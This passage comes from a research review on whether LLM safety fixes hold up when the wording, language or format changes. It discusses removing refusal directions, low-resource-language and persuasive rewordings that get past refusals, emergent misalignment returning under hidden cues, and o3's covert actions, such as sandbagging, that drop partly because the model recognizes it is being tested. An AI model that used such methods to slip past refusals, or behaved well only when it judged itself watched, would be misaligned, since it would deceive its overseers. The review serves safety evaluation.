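| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Transfer was asymmetric. The English direction worked in every language, while the Bashkir direction hardly affected English. High numbers in the last two columns can mislead, because the model already complied with most Bashkir and Tajik requests. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the possible increase each removal achieved:

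Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Δ is (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.81 for the English direction on Bashkir requests and zero for the Tajik direction on Tajik requests. The Bashkir direction made the model refuse *more* Bashkir requests.

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions failed to change refusals reliably in any language. That is too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, or 63% of the possible increase. A weak direction is also expected in languages where the model rarely refuses, since there is little refusal behaviour to measure. The Bashkir signal most resembled the English one several layers after the layer Ivanova used, so a test at the later layer might have given a different result. The study covers one model and relies on machine translations, which Ivanova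 checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages when researchers intervene this way. The result doesn't show that the model had recognized the harm, because adding the direction also makes models refuse harmless requests.

### A weak connection to the English signal

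Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured the connection without changing the models' activations. They had native speakers correct translations of harmful requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and write localized versions. For each language, they subtracted the average activation for safe requests from the average for harmful ones, as in English, and calculated how much of the English direction the result contained:

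retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

A language whose difference was (1, 1) would retain 7/25, or 28%, of the English refusal signal if the English direction is (3, 4), as in the example above. A negative share means harmful requests in that language move the activations away from the English refusal signal.

Oppong and colleagues published 24 such figures, for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, four languages and both versions of the requests. Twenty-two were below 10%, and twelve of those were negative. The other two were for Swahili in Llama, which retained about 27% for translated requests and 28% for localized ones. Local phrasing therefore made little difference there, and the two versions pointed in almost the same direction in every language.

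Oppong and colleagues say this evidence is correlational. They found a weak signal alongside a low probability of standard refusal phrases, but they did not restore the signal to see whether refusals returned. Poor comprehension could cause both, since the models often repeated prompts or changed language, and their tokenizers split Amharic words into many fragments. The study also uses only English for comparison. Including German would have shown how much of the English signal remains in another language where refusals work.

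### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A model can recognize a request as harmful without refusing it only if it represents harmfulness separately from its decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues tested for this separation by examining activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the closing markers that follow it. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the markers, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

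The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction after the markers. Adding either one to Llama 3's activations produced refusals of harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two. They therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good causal evidence that the two directions do different things.

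Fine-tuning on 50 to 400 examples of compliance also made the model answer harmful requests that it had previously refused, but hardly changed its harmfulness signal.

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to classify requests that the models had handled wrongly. The table shows how often this classification was correct. The persuasion column covers harmful requests reworded with persuasive arguments, and the last column covers harmless requests that the models refused.

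| Model | Plain harmful requests answered | Persuasive harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 75.0% | 91.6% |

Llama 2 may have detected harm in most of the plain requests it answered but failed to refuse them. For Qwen2, the signal marked only 54.6% of such requests as harmful, so the model may not have detected harm in the rest. The cutoff between harmful and harmless was fixed at zero, and a better one might change these percentages.

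Persuasive arguments sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal itself, which is evidence against the model having recognized the harm but complied anyway in those cases. Persuasion changes more than the form of a request, but past-tense questions may work similarly because they can also make a request seem innocent.

The last column supports the surface-cue explanation. The requests in that column contained alarming language, and the models refused them even though the harmfulness signal was usually low. Something else in the prompt must have caused the refusals, most likely the alarming words.

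### Whether recognition survives translation

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) make the most direct case that a model can recognize a harmful request and still not refuse it. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

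Aziz and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. In most languages, the scores separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85, even where the model rarely refused. Scores for harmful requests were lower overall in the low-resource languages. A harmful request could therefore score well above harmless ones in the same language but still below the level that normally leads to refusal.

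If that is the problem, a lower cutoff should help. Aziz and colleagues set a new cutoff using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. A program then added the direction to requests above the cutoff and removed it from the others. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from about 34 percentage points in the unmodified models to 54.5. This is better evidence than a rise in refusals alone, because refusing harmless requests narrows the gap. Even with the direction added, the models still did not refuse some harmful requests, so the cutoff was not the only problem.

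The result depends on the harmless requests, which were ordinary instructions with little resemblance to the harmful ones. A score could separate the two by topic or tone rather than by harm. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tested this possibility with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The probe was trained in English and applied to machine translations. One version of the test used ordinary harmless instructions, and the other used prompts from XSTest, in which the harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones.

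| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: ordinary / similar | Aya Expanse 8B: ordinary / similar |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 / 0.993 | 0.989 / 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 / 0.931 | 0.999 / 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 / 0.791 | 0.977 / 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 / 0.786 | 0.983 / 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 / 0.561 | 0.912 / 0.547 |

Measured by AUC, the probe still worked in French with similar requests but was barely better than guessing in Amharic. Results for Swahili and Telugu were in between. Much of the recognition that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages may therefore depend on surface differences between their two sets of requests.

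Translation quality doesn't explain the pattern well. Telugu and Vietnamese scored almost the same when the researchers translated the prompts back into English, yet Qwen's AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, back-translation can miss mistranslated expressions. Many harmless XSTest prompts depend on English expressions like "kill the lights", which a word-for-word translation may turn into questions about killing, and translating them back could restore the original English.

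The study is small, with 450 prompts and nine languages besides English. The 200 prompts labelled harmful are also described as "safe requests", probably by mistake, since XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Languages whose words the models split into more tokens tended to have larger drops. After Balani and Panda accounted for this splitting and for translation quality, the effect of a language's resource level was no longer statistically significant.

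Findings also differ on whether the signal appears in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues found useful scores in Amharic and Swahili, while Oppong and colleagues, using similar models, found almost none of the English direction in Amharic. The two studies used different requests, layers and reference directions, and no study has yet varied these one at a time.

### Comparing the explanations

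The evidence from low-resource languages best fits a mixture of two causes: the models only partly recognize harm, and the signal of harm is too weak to trigger refusal. The balance varies by language, and in Amharic the models may recognize little beyond surface cues. General instability is a poor explanation for large changes in one direction, such as models refusing half as many harmful requests while still rarely refusing ordinary harmless ones. Ordinary requests are an easy test, however, and instability may still affect refusals of borderline ones.

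Unsafe answers increase sharply when researchers reword requests to remove alarming language, which is consistent with models relying on surface cues to decide when to refuse. In agents, the refusal signal is weaker during tool calls, and restoring it prevented some unsafe calls. This suggests that a weak signal contributes to unsafe behavior there too.

A successful fix does little to identify the cause, because training on refusals in the failing form could fill a gap in the safety data, teach the model a new cue or strengthen the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. The four explanations do make different predictions about what happens before such training.

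| Explanation | Form shift that should fail | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization | A form that the model understands well but its safety data lack | Refusals hold in that form without any training on it |
| Surface cues | A rewording that removes alarming words and keeps the intent | Refusals hold without the words, and harmless requests containing them get answers |
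| Recognition without refusal | A form that weakens the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact | The model's activations no longer separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones |
| General instability | Almost any change, with new errors on harmful and harmless requests alike | Unsafe answers increase sharply, but decisions on similar harmless requests stay the same |

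## Testing whether a particular fix holds

A model may rarely give unsafe answers in Swahili because of its latest safety fix, earlier safety training or its poor Swahili. Testers can't tell which from the rate of unsafe answers after the fix alone. To measure the fix's effect, they need rates for the same model with and without it, on the same requests in the same wording, language and format.

### Before and after

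Let b(T) be the unsafe compliance rate before the fix when requests arrive in form T, and a(T) the rate after it. Then:

- **Reduction:** D(T) = b(T) − a(T)
- **Share removed:** D(T) / b(T)

Comparing D(T) with D(0), the reduction on the canonical form, shows how much of the effect carries over. In an invented example, a tester sends 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in four forms, first to the model without the fix and then to the same model with it.

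| Form | Unsafe: before / after | Reduction | Share removed | Confused answers, before and after | Harmless refused: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct English | 40% / 4% | 36 points | 90% | 0% | 3% / 6% |
| Reworded English | 42% / 5% | 37 points | 88% | 0% | 3% / 41% |
| Answer as a table | 6% / 2% | 4 points | 67% | 0% | 3% / 6% |
| Swahili | 8% / 6% | 2 points | 25% | 80% | 2% / 3% |

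The unsafe rates after the fix are low in every form (4%, 5%, 2% and 6%), but the other columns suggest that the fix does not hold in all of them. The model now refuses 41% of harmless reworded requests, so it has probably learned to refuse that style of request whatever its purpose.

The untreated model rarely gave unsafe answers in tables, so the reduction there could not have exceeded 6 points and looks poor next to 36. The share of unsafe answers removed is a fairer comparison, but for tables it depends on a fall from 12 unsafe answers to 4, which is too few to show much about the fix either way.

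In Swahili, the model misunderstood 160 of the 200 harmful requests. Among the 40 it understood, unsafe answers fell from 16 (40%) to 12 (30%). In English, they fell from 40% to 4%. The fix is much less effective in Swahili than in English, but including the misunderstood requests in the results hides this.

When choosing models for a study of safety fixes, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a benchmark only if the model's safety score before any fix was above 0.05 and below 0.9. The upper limit left room to improve. They set the lower limit because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks an ability the task requires.

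Any further training can change how a model answers, so the best comparison for a model with the safety fix is a copy that gets the same further training without the safety examples. Yoon and colleagues did almost this with a pair of Qwen3 models, training the comparison model on ordinary examples in place of the safety ones.

### Leaving out one form at a time

A fix can succeed on a test prompt because its training data included the same request or the same form, or because it works more generally. To tell these explanations apart, testers have to use requests and forms that were both absent from the training data.

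| | Form used in training | Form left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| **Request used in training** | Measures memory of the training examples | Measures whether a learned refusal carries over to another form |
| **New request** | The ordinary test | Measures whether the fix works on new requests in a new form |

Leave-one-shift-out testing fills in the bottom right cell for each form in turn:

1. List the forms and group those that resemble each other. Paraphrases from one translation system, for example, make up a single group.
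2. Divide the seed requests into training, tuning and test sets. Every version of a seed stays in the same set as the seed, and so do its near-duplicates.
3. Leave out one group of forms. Train the fix on the training seeds in all the other forms, and use only the tuning seeds in those forms to choose settings.
4. Send the test seeds to the untreated and treated models, in both the canonical form and the forms left out. Do the same with harmless requests.
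5. Train a second version that includes the missing group, with the same total number of examples. The difference between the two versions estimates what the model lost by not seeing those forms.
6. Repeat with each group, and report the results separately.

With five groups, this takes at least ten training runs, and more if the tester repeats each one to measure random variation. The variation can be large. In a study described below, Qwen3-8B trained with one method gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of AdvBench requests in a single run, but to an average of 9.7% over three runs with a slightly different division of the data.

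It is easy to separate test prompts from training prompts in one respect but not another. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested their past-tense training on new requests but not on a new form. Neuwinger and colleagues left at least 16 languages out of training, but the same pipeline generated the prompts in every language. Versions of one seed also aren't independent evidence. Twenty rewordings of each of ten seeds are closer to ten observations than to 200, so any margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole seeds. Chen and colleagues similarly counted the underlying scenarios in a set of prompts built from templates.

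Most published examples hold out kinds of attack from training rather than form shifts, and many concern detectors, which are separate programs that flag bad prompts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), for example, tests a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. For each of four families of attack, the researchers kept the whole family out of training and tuning, and they divided the harmless prompts so that none appeared in more than one set. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. It may have learned something general, or all four families may differ from the harmless prompts in the same obvious way.

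The first step groups related forms because those left in the training data can make a held-out form look easier than it is. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a detector was nearly perfect on three types of attack absent from its training data. All three belonged to one larger group, and the researchers say that similar types still in the training data improved the results. Leaving out the whole group would have been a harder test.

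A fix doesn't always need varied training examples. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales a few of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. When trained only on plain harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, with 10.3% over-refusal, compared with 96.6% and 10.1% when the training data also included two kinds of attack. But in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), models trained to draft and check an answer before replying resisted two unseen attacks better when their training data covered more kinds of attack. The narrower dataset was a subset of the full one, so its smaller size may explain part of that difference.

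### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Holding out a form of prompt to test a fix only covers forms that somebody thought of. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found fixes that passed ordinary tests but failed when a prompt contained a cue from the data that had caused the problem.

The problem was emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. A model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in reply to harmless questions. This failure is different from answering harmful requests, but testers can measure safety fixes for it the same way.

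Dubiński and colleagues studied three common repairs:

- **Dilution:** mix the bad examples with a larger amount of harmless data.
- **Later training:** train on the bad examples first and on harmless conversations afterwards.
- **Reframing:** change the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. In inoculation prompting, developers do this with an added instruction, such as one telling the model to behave badly, and leave it out when people use the model.

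The ordinary test had eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, with 100 answers to each. The cued tests used the same questions with prompts that resembled the bad training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction in the system prompt to answer in a code template. For models whose training prompts included a statement that the insecure code was for teaching, the cue was a similar statement about a class.

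| Repair | Model | Misaligned, ordinary test | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution (20% insecure code) | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Dilution (20% insecure code) | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Later training (10,000 conversations) | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Reframing as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The dilution results are strong evidence that an ordinary test can miss a serious problem. Misbehaviour rates on ordinary prompts stayed below those limits even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. Dilution did also help in the cued test. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier tests in which GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone misbehaved 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that suggested coding. If those tests were comparable, dilution removed nearly all the misbehaviour on ordinary prompts and about two-thirds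 of it with the cue. The reduction in percentage points was larger with the cue because the starting rate was much higher.

A cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a question about boredom on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

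The evidence against later training is much weaker. The 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers in 2,400, mostly to two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in this test, so the repair was incomplete, but it removed almost all of the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which used more realistic training. In that study, safety training eliminated misalignment in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agents.

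Inoculation prompting produced the least predictable cues for misbehaviour. When GPT-4.1 models were trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious, they behaved well without a system prompt but misbehaved under prompts that only asked for honesty or truth-seeking. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on versions trained on secure code, so the prompts alone did not cause the misbehaviour.

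In a related test, training on 90 examples gave GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question included a distinctive formatting instruction from those examples. Most inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt, but nearly always did when the system prompt repeated the inoculation instruction used in training. An instruction with the opposite meaning could also bring the persona back, as could a harmless instruction about role-play, though the effect of the role-play instruction ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, only cues that closely resembled that prompt brought the persona back, so the wider range of cues may not be typical.

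Two changes made inoculation safer. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the original training instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and none appeared under the similar and opposite prompts. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples reduced misalignment from 6.3% to 3.1%. The experiments used small amounts of supervised fine-tuning on deliberately bad data. They did not include reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how common the problem is in commercial models.

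### Why random rewording can miss it

A paraphrase of a question about boredom on a road trip is unlikely to mention fish. Suppose one reworded prompt in 1,000 contains the cue, and 8.7% of answers to prompts with the cue are misaligned. A tester who collects one answer to each of 10,000 reworded prompts should expect 0.87 misaligned answers and has about a 42% chance of seeing none. A tester who knew about the recipes could expect nearly nine from 100 prompts about fishing.

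Testing in forms very different from the bad data doesn't help either. Refusal training tends to fail on prompts far from its examples, but these repaired models failed on prompts close to the examples that had caused the trouble. Tests in an unusual language or layout could therefore be among the least likely to expose the problem. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who hasn't seen the bad data is unlikely to guess the cue, and that trying every possible cue may be impractical.

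Emergent misalignment may be harder to repair with later training than it first appears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. They conclude that answer length largely explained the apparently rapid repair.

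This qualifies claims about how strong and permanent repairs are, but it doesn't contradict the results with cues, because Rao and colleagues did not test cues. It also suggests that the results of the later-training experiment could depend on differences between chat answers and code other than their safety. Dubiński and colleagues got consistent results with a second set of harmless conversations, so an oddity of one dataset is a less likely explanation, but a general difference between conversation and code remains possible.

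Rao and colleagues also tested their models on a standard benchmark of harmful requests and found no strong sign of the misalignment. The models misbehaved mainly on harmless questions, so a badly misaligned model could have passed a test that measured only refusals.

### Better transfer to unfamiliar prompts

Some fixes do carry over to prompts very different from their training data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether DPO transfers better when a model learns from easy examples before hard ones. They trained each of three models on about 7,400 pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. Other developers had already removed the models' refusals, so the models gave unsafe answers at high rates before this training.

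To rank the pairs, they had the untreated model answer each prompt and compared its answer with the safe and unsafe ones:

margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

A high margin means the model already leans towards the safe answer, so the pair is easy. Training then ran in three stages of increasing difficulty. DPO limits how far a model moves from a fixed reference copy, and the method replaced that copy with the newly trained model after each stage.

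The table gives the average unsafe compliance rate on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests.

| Model | Untreated | Ordinary DPO | Staged DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 38.1% | 13.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 73.9% | 10.3% | 2.6% |

Ordinary DPO removed more than half of the unsafe answers on these unfamiliar benchmarks. The staged version reduced the rate of unsafe answers further for every model and benchmark, and over-refusal on XSTest was 1.1% or lower. Scores on a general knowledge test were 1 to 3 points lower than with ordinary DPO.

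We can't tell from these results how much of the effect was lost outside the training distribution, because D(0), the reduction in unsafe answers on familiar prompts, is missing. For those prompts, Kumar and colleagues reported only how often a model gave the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one, not how often it wrote an unsafe answer.

GPT-4o-mini both selected the training pairs and scored the answers, so a model could learn to match that judge's particular standard of safety. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had labelled safe and judged 13 of them unsafe. If that error rate applied throughout, the average rate of unsafe answers would be about 33% for ordinary DPO and 21% for staged DPO, rather than the reported 23.5% and 9.9%. The error rate for the trained models may be lower, because the sample also included answers from untreated models.

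### How different the test prompts were

Kumar and colleagues checked that the benchmark prompts really differed from the training prompts with a classifier two-sample test:

1. Convert every prompt into an embedding.
2. Take equal numbers of training and benchmark prompts, and train a simple classifier to tell which set each one came from.
3. Measure its AUC on prompts that it has not seen, where 0.5 is guessing.
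4. As a control, repeat the test with two random halves of the training set.

The AUC was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI, compared with 0.503 for the control. A second embedding model gave similar results. The benchmarks were therefore clearly different from the training data, and these measurements are better evidence that they are "out of distribution" than a difference in name.

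A high AUC doesn't show that the difference matters for safety. If every benchmark prompt were a command and every training prompt a question, a classifier could separate them perfectly even if the model treated both alike. AdvBench was the easiest benchmark to separate from the training data, but it wasn't always the hardest for the models. After ordinary DPO, Yi gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of AdvBench requests and 17.8% of SORRY-Bench requests.

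The benchmark differed from the training prompts in topic as well as style. Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the benchmark prompts. In these rare categories, staged DPO had an unsafe rate of 7.5%, compared with 29.7% for ordinary DPO. In the common categories, the rates were 4.4% and 16.5%. Staged DPO therefore cut the unsafe rate by almost the same proportion in both groups, 75% in the rare categories and 73% in the common ones. Kumar and colleagues stress that the improvement was largest where training data were scarcest, which is true when it is measured in percentage points.

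### Models that recognize a test

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used much more varied test environments in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 environments across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks.

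The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, so the training affected behaviour well beyond its own examples. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that someone might be testing them. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that lacking it increased them, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing the tests.

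New environments don't automatically solve this problem. If they all look like tests, they share a cue that real use may lack, just as two hospitals may share a shortcut. Testers can separately analyze runs in which the model's output mentions a test, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

### Tests that also select the fix

A held-out test loses some of its value when researchers use it to choose between fixes. This can happen even with careful precautions, as a study by Chen and colleagues shows. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten problems, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents tried to improve small open models on three to five benchmarks per problem. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test examples.

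Each problem also had a held-out benchmark that the agents could not see, and the operating system blocked access to its data. This benchmark had to involve the same cause of misbehaviour in a different setting. For deception, for example, every benchmark concerned models that lie under pressure rather than when told to. The setting changed more for some problems than for others. For hidden instructions in documents, the held-out benchmark changed the format by giving the model tools. For power-seeking, it used new games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimizing for.

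The highest-ranked method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. This is good evidence of transfer, because the ranking did not use the hidden scores. For the later tests, however, Chen and colleagues chose whichever leading method did best on the hidden benchmark, and they acknowledge that this turned the benchmark into tuning data. They also used the same benchmark to measure success on larger models, so those results are not fully independent of that choice.

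Their cleaner test used simulated conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios and judged the model's behaviour. These scores were not used to select any method. The chosen methods did better than the untreated models on almost every problem, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Methods optimized on a single benchmark did not generalize well, which supports using several kinds of prompt while developing a fix.

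Methods could still train for the test even though its examples were hidden. A monitor found that ten of the 1,601 proposed methods used training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the ten reached the top three.

The harmless control was weaker than the held-out tests. The main runs rejected methods that lowered scores for knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points could still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods. The main runs also had no separate limit on over-refusal, although later runs with larger models rejected methods that increased over-refusal or awareness of being tested.

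Chen and colleagues first called their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to well-characterized failures. The narrower claim fits the evidence better because the agents could only work on problems that already had benchmarks.

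## Choosing shifts that are informative

Nobody can test a safety fix in every wording, language and format, so testers have to choose which shifts to try. A shift is informative if testing it could change their judgement of the fix. A test isn't worth running if they already know the result or would release the model regardless of it.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) expanded 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests of four models. The stronger models coped well with surface changes that kept the meaning, so the result of another test of that kind would be predictable and would tell us little about those models' arithmetic.

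An invented example shows how much the choice of rewording matters. A tester thinks a fix is equally likely to respond to intent or to rely on alarming words. If a paraphrase keeps the alarming words, the model has a 95% chance of refusing under either explanation, so the result leaves the odds at 50:50. Without those words, the chance of a refusal is 90% if the fix responds to intent and 20% if it relies on the words. A refusal then raises the probability that the fix responds to intent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%, and an unsafe answer lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 11%.

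### Why the ordinary test leaves the question open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but may behave differently on other data. They built 1,000 versions of a model that predicts eye pressure from genes, differing only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic variants they used. All did about equally well on new British participants, but performance varied much more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so the British results were almost no help in choosing a version that would work well for non-British participants.

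Developers can look for informative forms by training the same fix several times, changing only the random seed, and finding forms in which the copies disagree. D'Amour and colleagues did something similar with 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury. The versions scored nearly the same on ordinary test records. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant, the scores fell and varied more between versions. Agreement between copies is weaker evidence, because every copy may have the same flaw.

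They also found that results on different stress tests often correlated poorly, even among models with equal scores on ordinary tests. Testing one demanding form therefore can't replace testing the others. They suggest designing tests around each application's requirements instead of relying on one standard set.

### Six criteria

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives three conditions for a good test outside the training distribution: the inputs clearly differ from the training data, each has a well-defined right answer, and most current models struggle with them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes invariance tests, in which a tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output and counts how often the output changes. These ideas lead to six criteria for choosing shifts to test safety fixes.

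A shift must preserve the intent of the request, because otherwise the original label may no longer be right. White noise is clearly a different input from a photograph, but it has no correct label. Adding a single word can also change a request. For example, "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" can have different answers.

A shift is informative only if the model understands the new form. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that random changes to prompts reduced accuracy by 7% for GPT-5 nano, 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36% for Gemma 2 2B. Testers can check comprehension by using the same form to ask harmless questions with known answers.

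A useful form also removes a cue on which the fix could rely. Image researchers separate cues by making them conflict, for example by giving an object the wrong texture. A tester can do the same with alarming words and intent:

| Request | With alarming words | Without alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Both kinds of fix refuse | Only a fix that responds to intent refuses |
| Harmless | Only a fix that relies on the words refuses | Neither kind refuses |

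The two cells where the fixes differ are the informative ones, and a test of direct harmful requests covers neither.

The test prompts should take a form that is absent from the data used to build and tune the fix. Past-tense questions were a demanding test of GPT-3.5 Turbo until Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained it on a few hundred of them. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's safety data, so they should treat the form's absence as unverified. A classifier can detect that two sets of prompts differ, but not whether the difference affects refusals.

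The altered form should be one that users would plausibly write. Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment-analysis tools that their makers recommend for social media, so they altered airline tweets by introducing typos, different place names and web addresses. Swapping the upper and lower case of a whole request is less realistic, although someone who leaves Caps Lock on will do it.

Finally, a shift should reveal failures that other shifts miss. Changing the place name altered the sentiment rating from Google's tool in 20.8% of cases and from Amazon's in 14.8%. Adding random web addresses and usernames altered Google's rating in 13.4% of cases and Amazon's in 24.8%. A tester who changed only place names would have judged Amazon's tool more stable and missed that it was more sensitive than Google's to web addresses and usernames.

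Every shift must meet the intent and comprehension criteria, because a result means little without them. Testers can trade the other four criteria against each other. A rare form may be worth testing if it removes a cue that the fix probably uses, and a common form may be worth testing even if it resembles the training data.

### When training on some forms protects others

Varied training data can also protect a model in forms the data doesn't contain, so a form that is new to the model may still be an easy test. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this should happen.

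Researchers trained three open reasoning models on 72,000 "cunning" questions, which look ordinary but contain a trap. One asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance suggests walking. Most of the questions had nothing to do with safety. The researchers then gave the trained models and the original ones the same safety training, which contained no disguised harmful requests. The table shows the share of answers rated unsafe or controversial on WildJailbreak, whose harmful requests are disguised.

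| Model | Untreated | Safety training only | Cunning questions, then safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 65% | 41% |

Adding the cunning questions lowered the rate for all three models on all three benchmarks, by 12 points on average. Over-refusal rose by 0.8 to 2 points.

To explain this, Wang and colleagues divide a request into its meaning, z, and its surface, n, which includes wording and framing. They approximate the model's internal representation of the request as

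h = Wz + Vn

where W and V are matrices. If V were zero, the surface would have no effect. The training questions contain many kinds of trap, and each kind links surface to meaning differently. A model that recovers the right meaning in all of them has to become insensitive to the ways in which their surfaces differ. These are the covered directions.

A new form moves the surface by an average amount ρ, at an angle α to the covered directions. The average change in the representation, D, then has an upper limit:

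D ≤ ρ × (C cos α + L sin α)

C is small when the model makes few errors on the training questions and those questions vary enough. L is the model's sensitivity to surface changes that training did not cover. Suppose ρ = 10, C = 0.1 and L = 1:

| Angle between the new form and the covered directions | Upper limit on D |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 |
| 30° | 5.9 |
| 90° | 10.0 |

At 30°, most of the change lies in covered directions, but the uncovered part accounts for most of the limit. A high limit means only that the training gives no guarantee, not that a failure is likely.

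A second result extends this to refusals. A shift is most likely to reverse a refusal if the model only narrowly refused the original request, because a small change in the representation can then be enough. Seeds that the model narrowly refuses may therefore be more informative in a pilot than seeds it refuses with near certainty.

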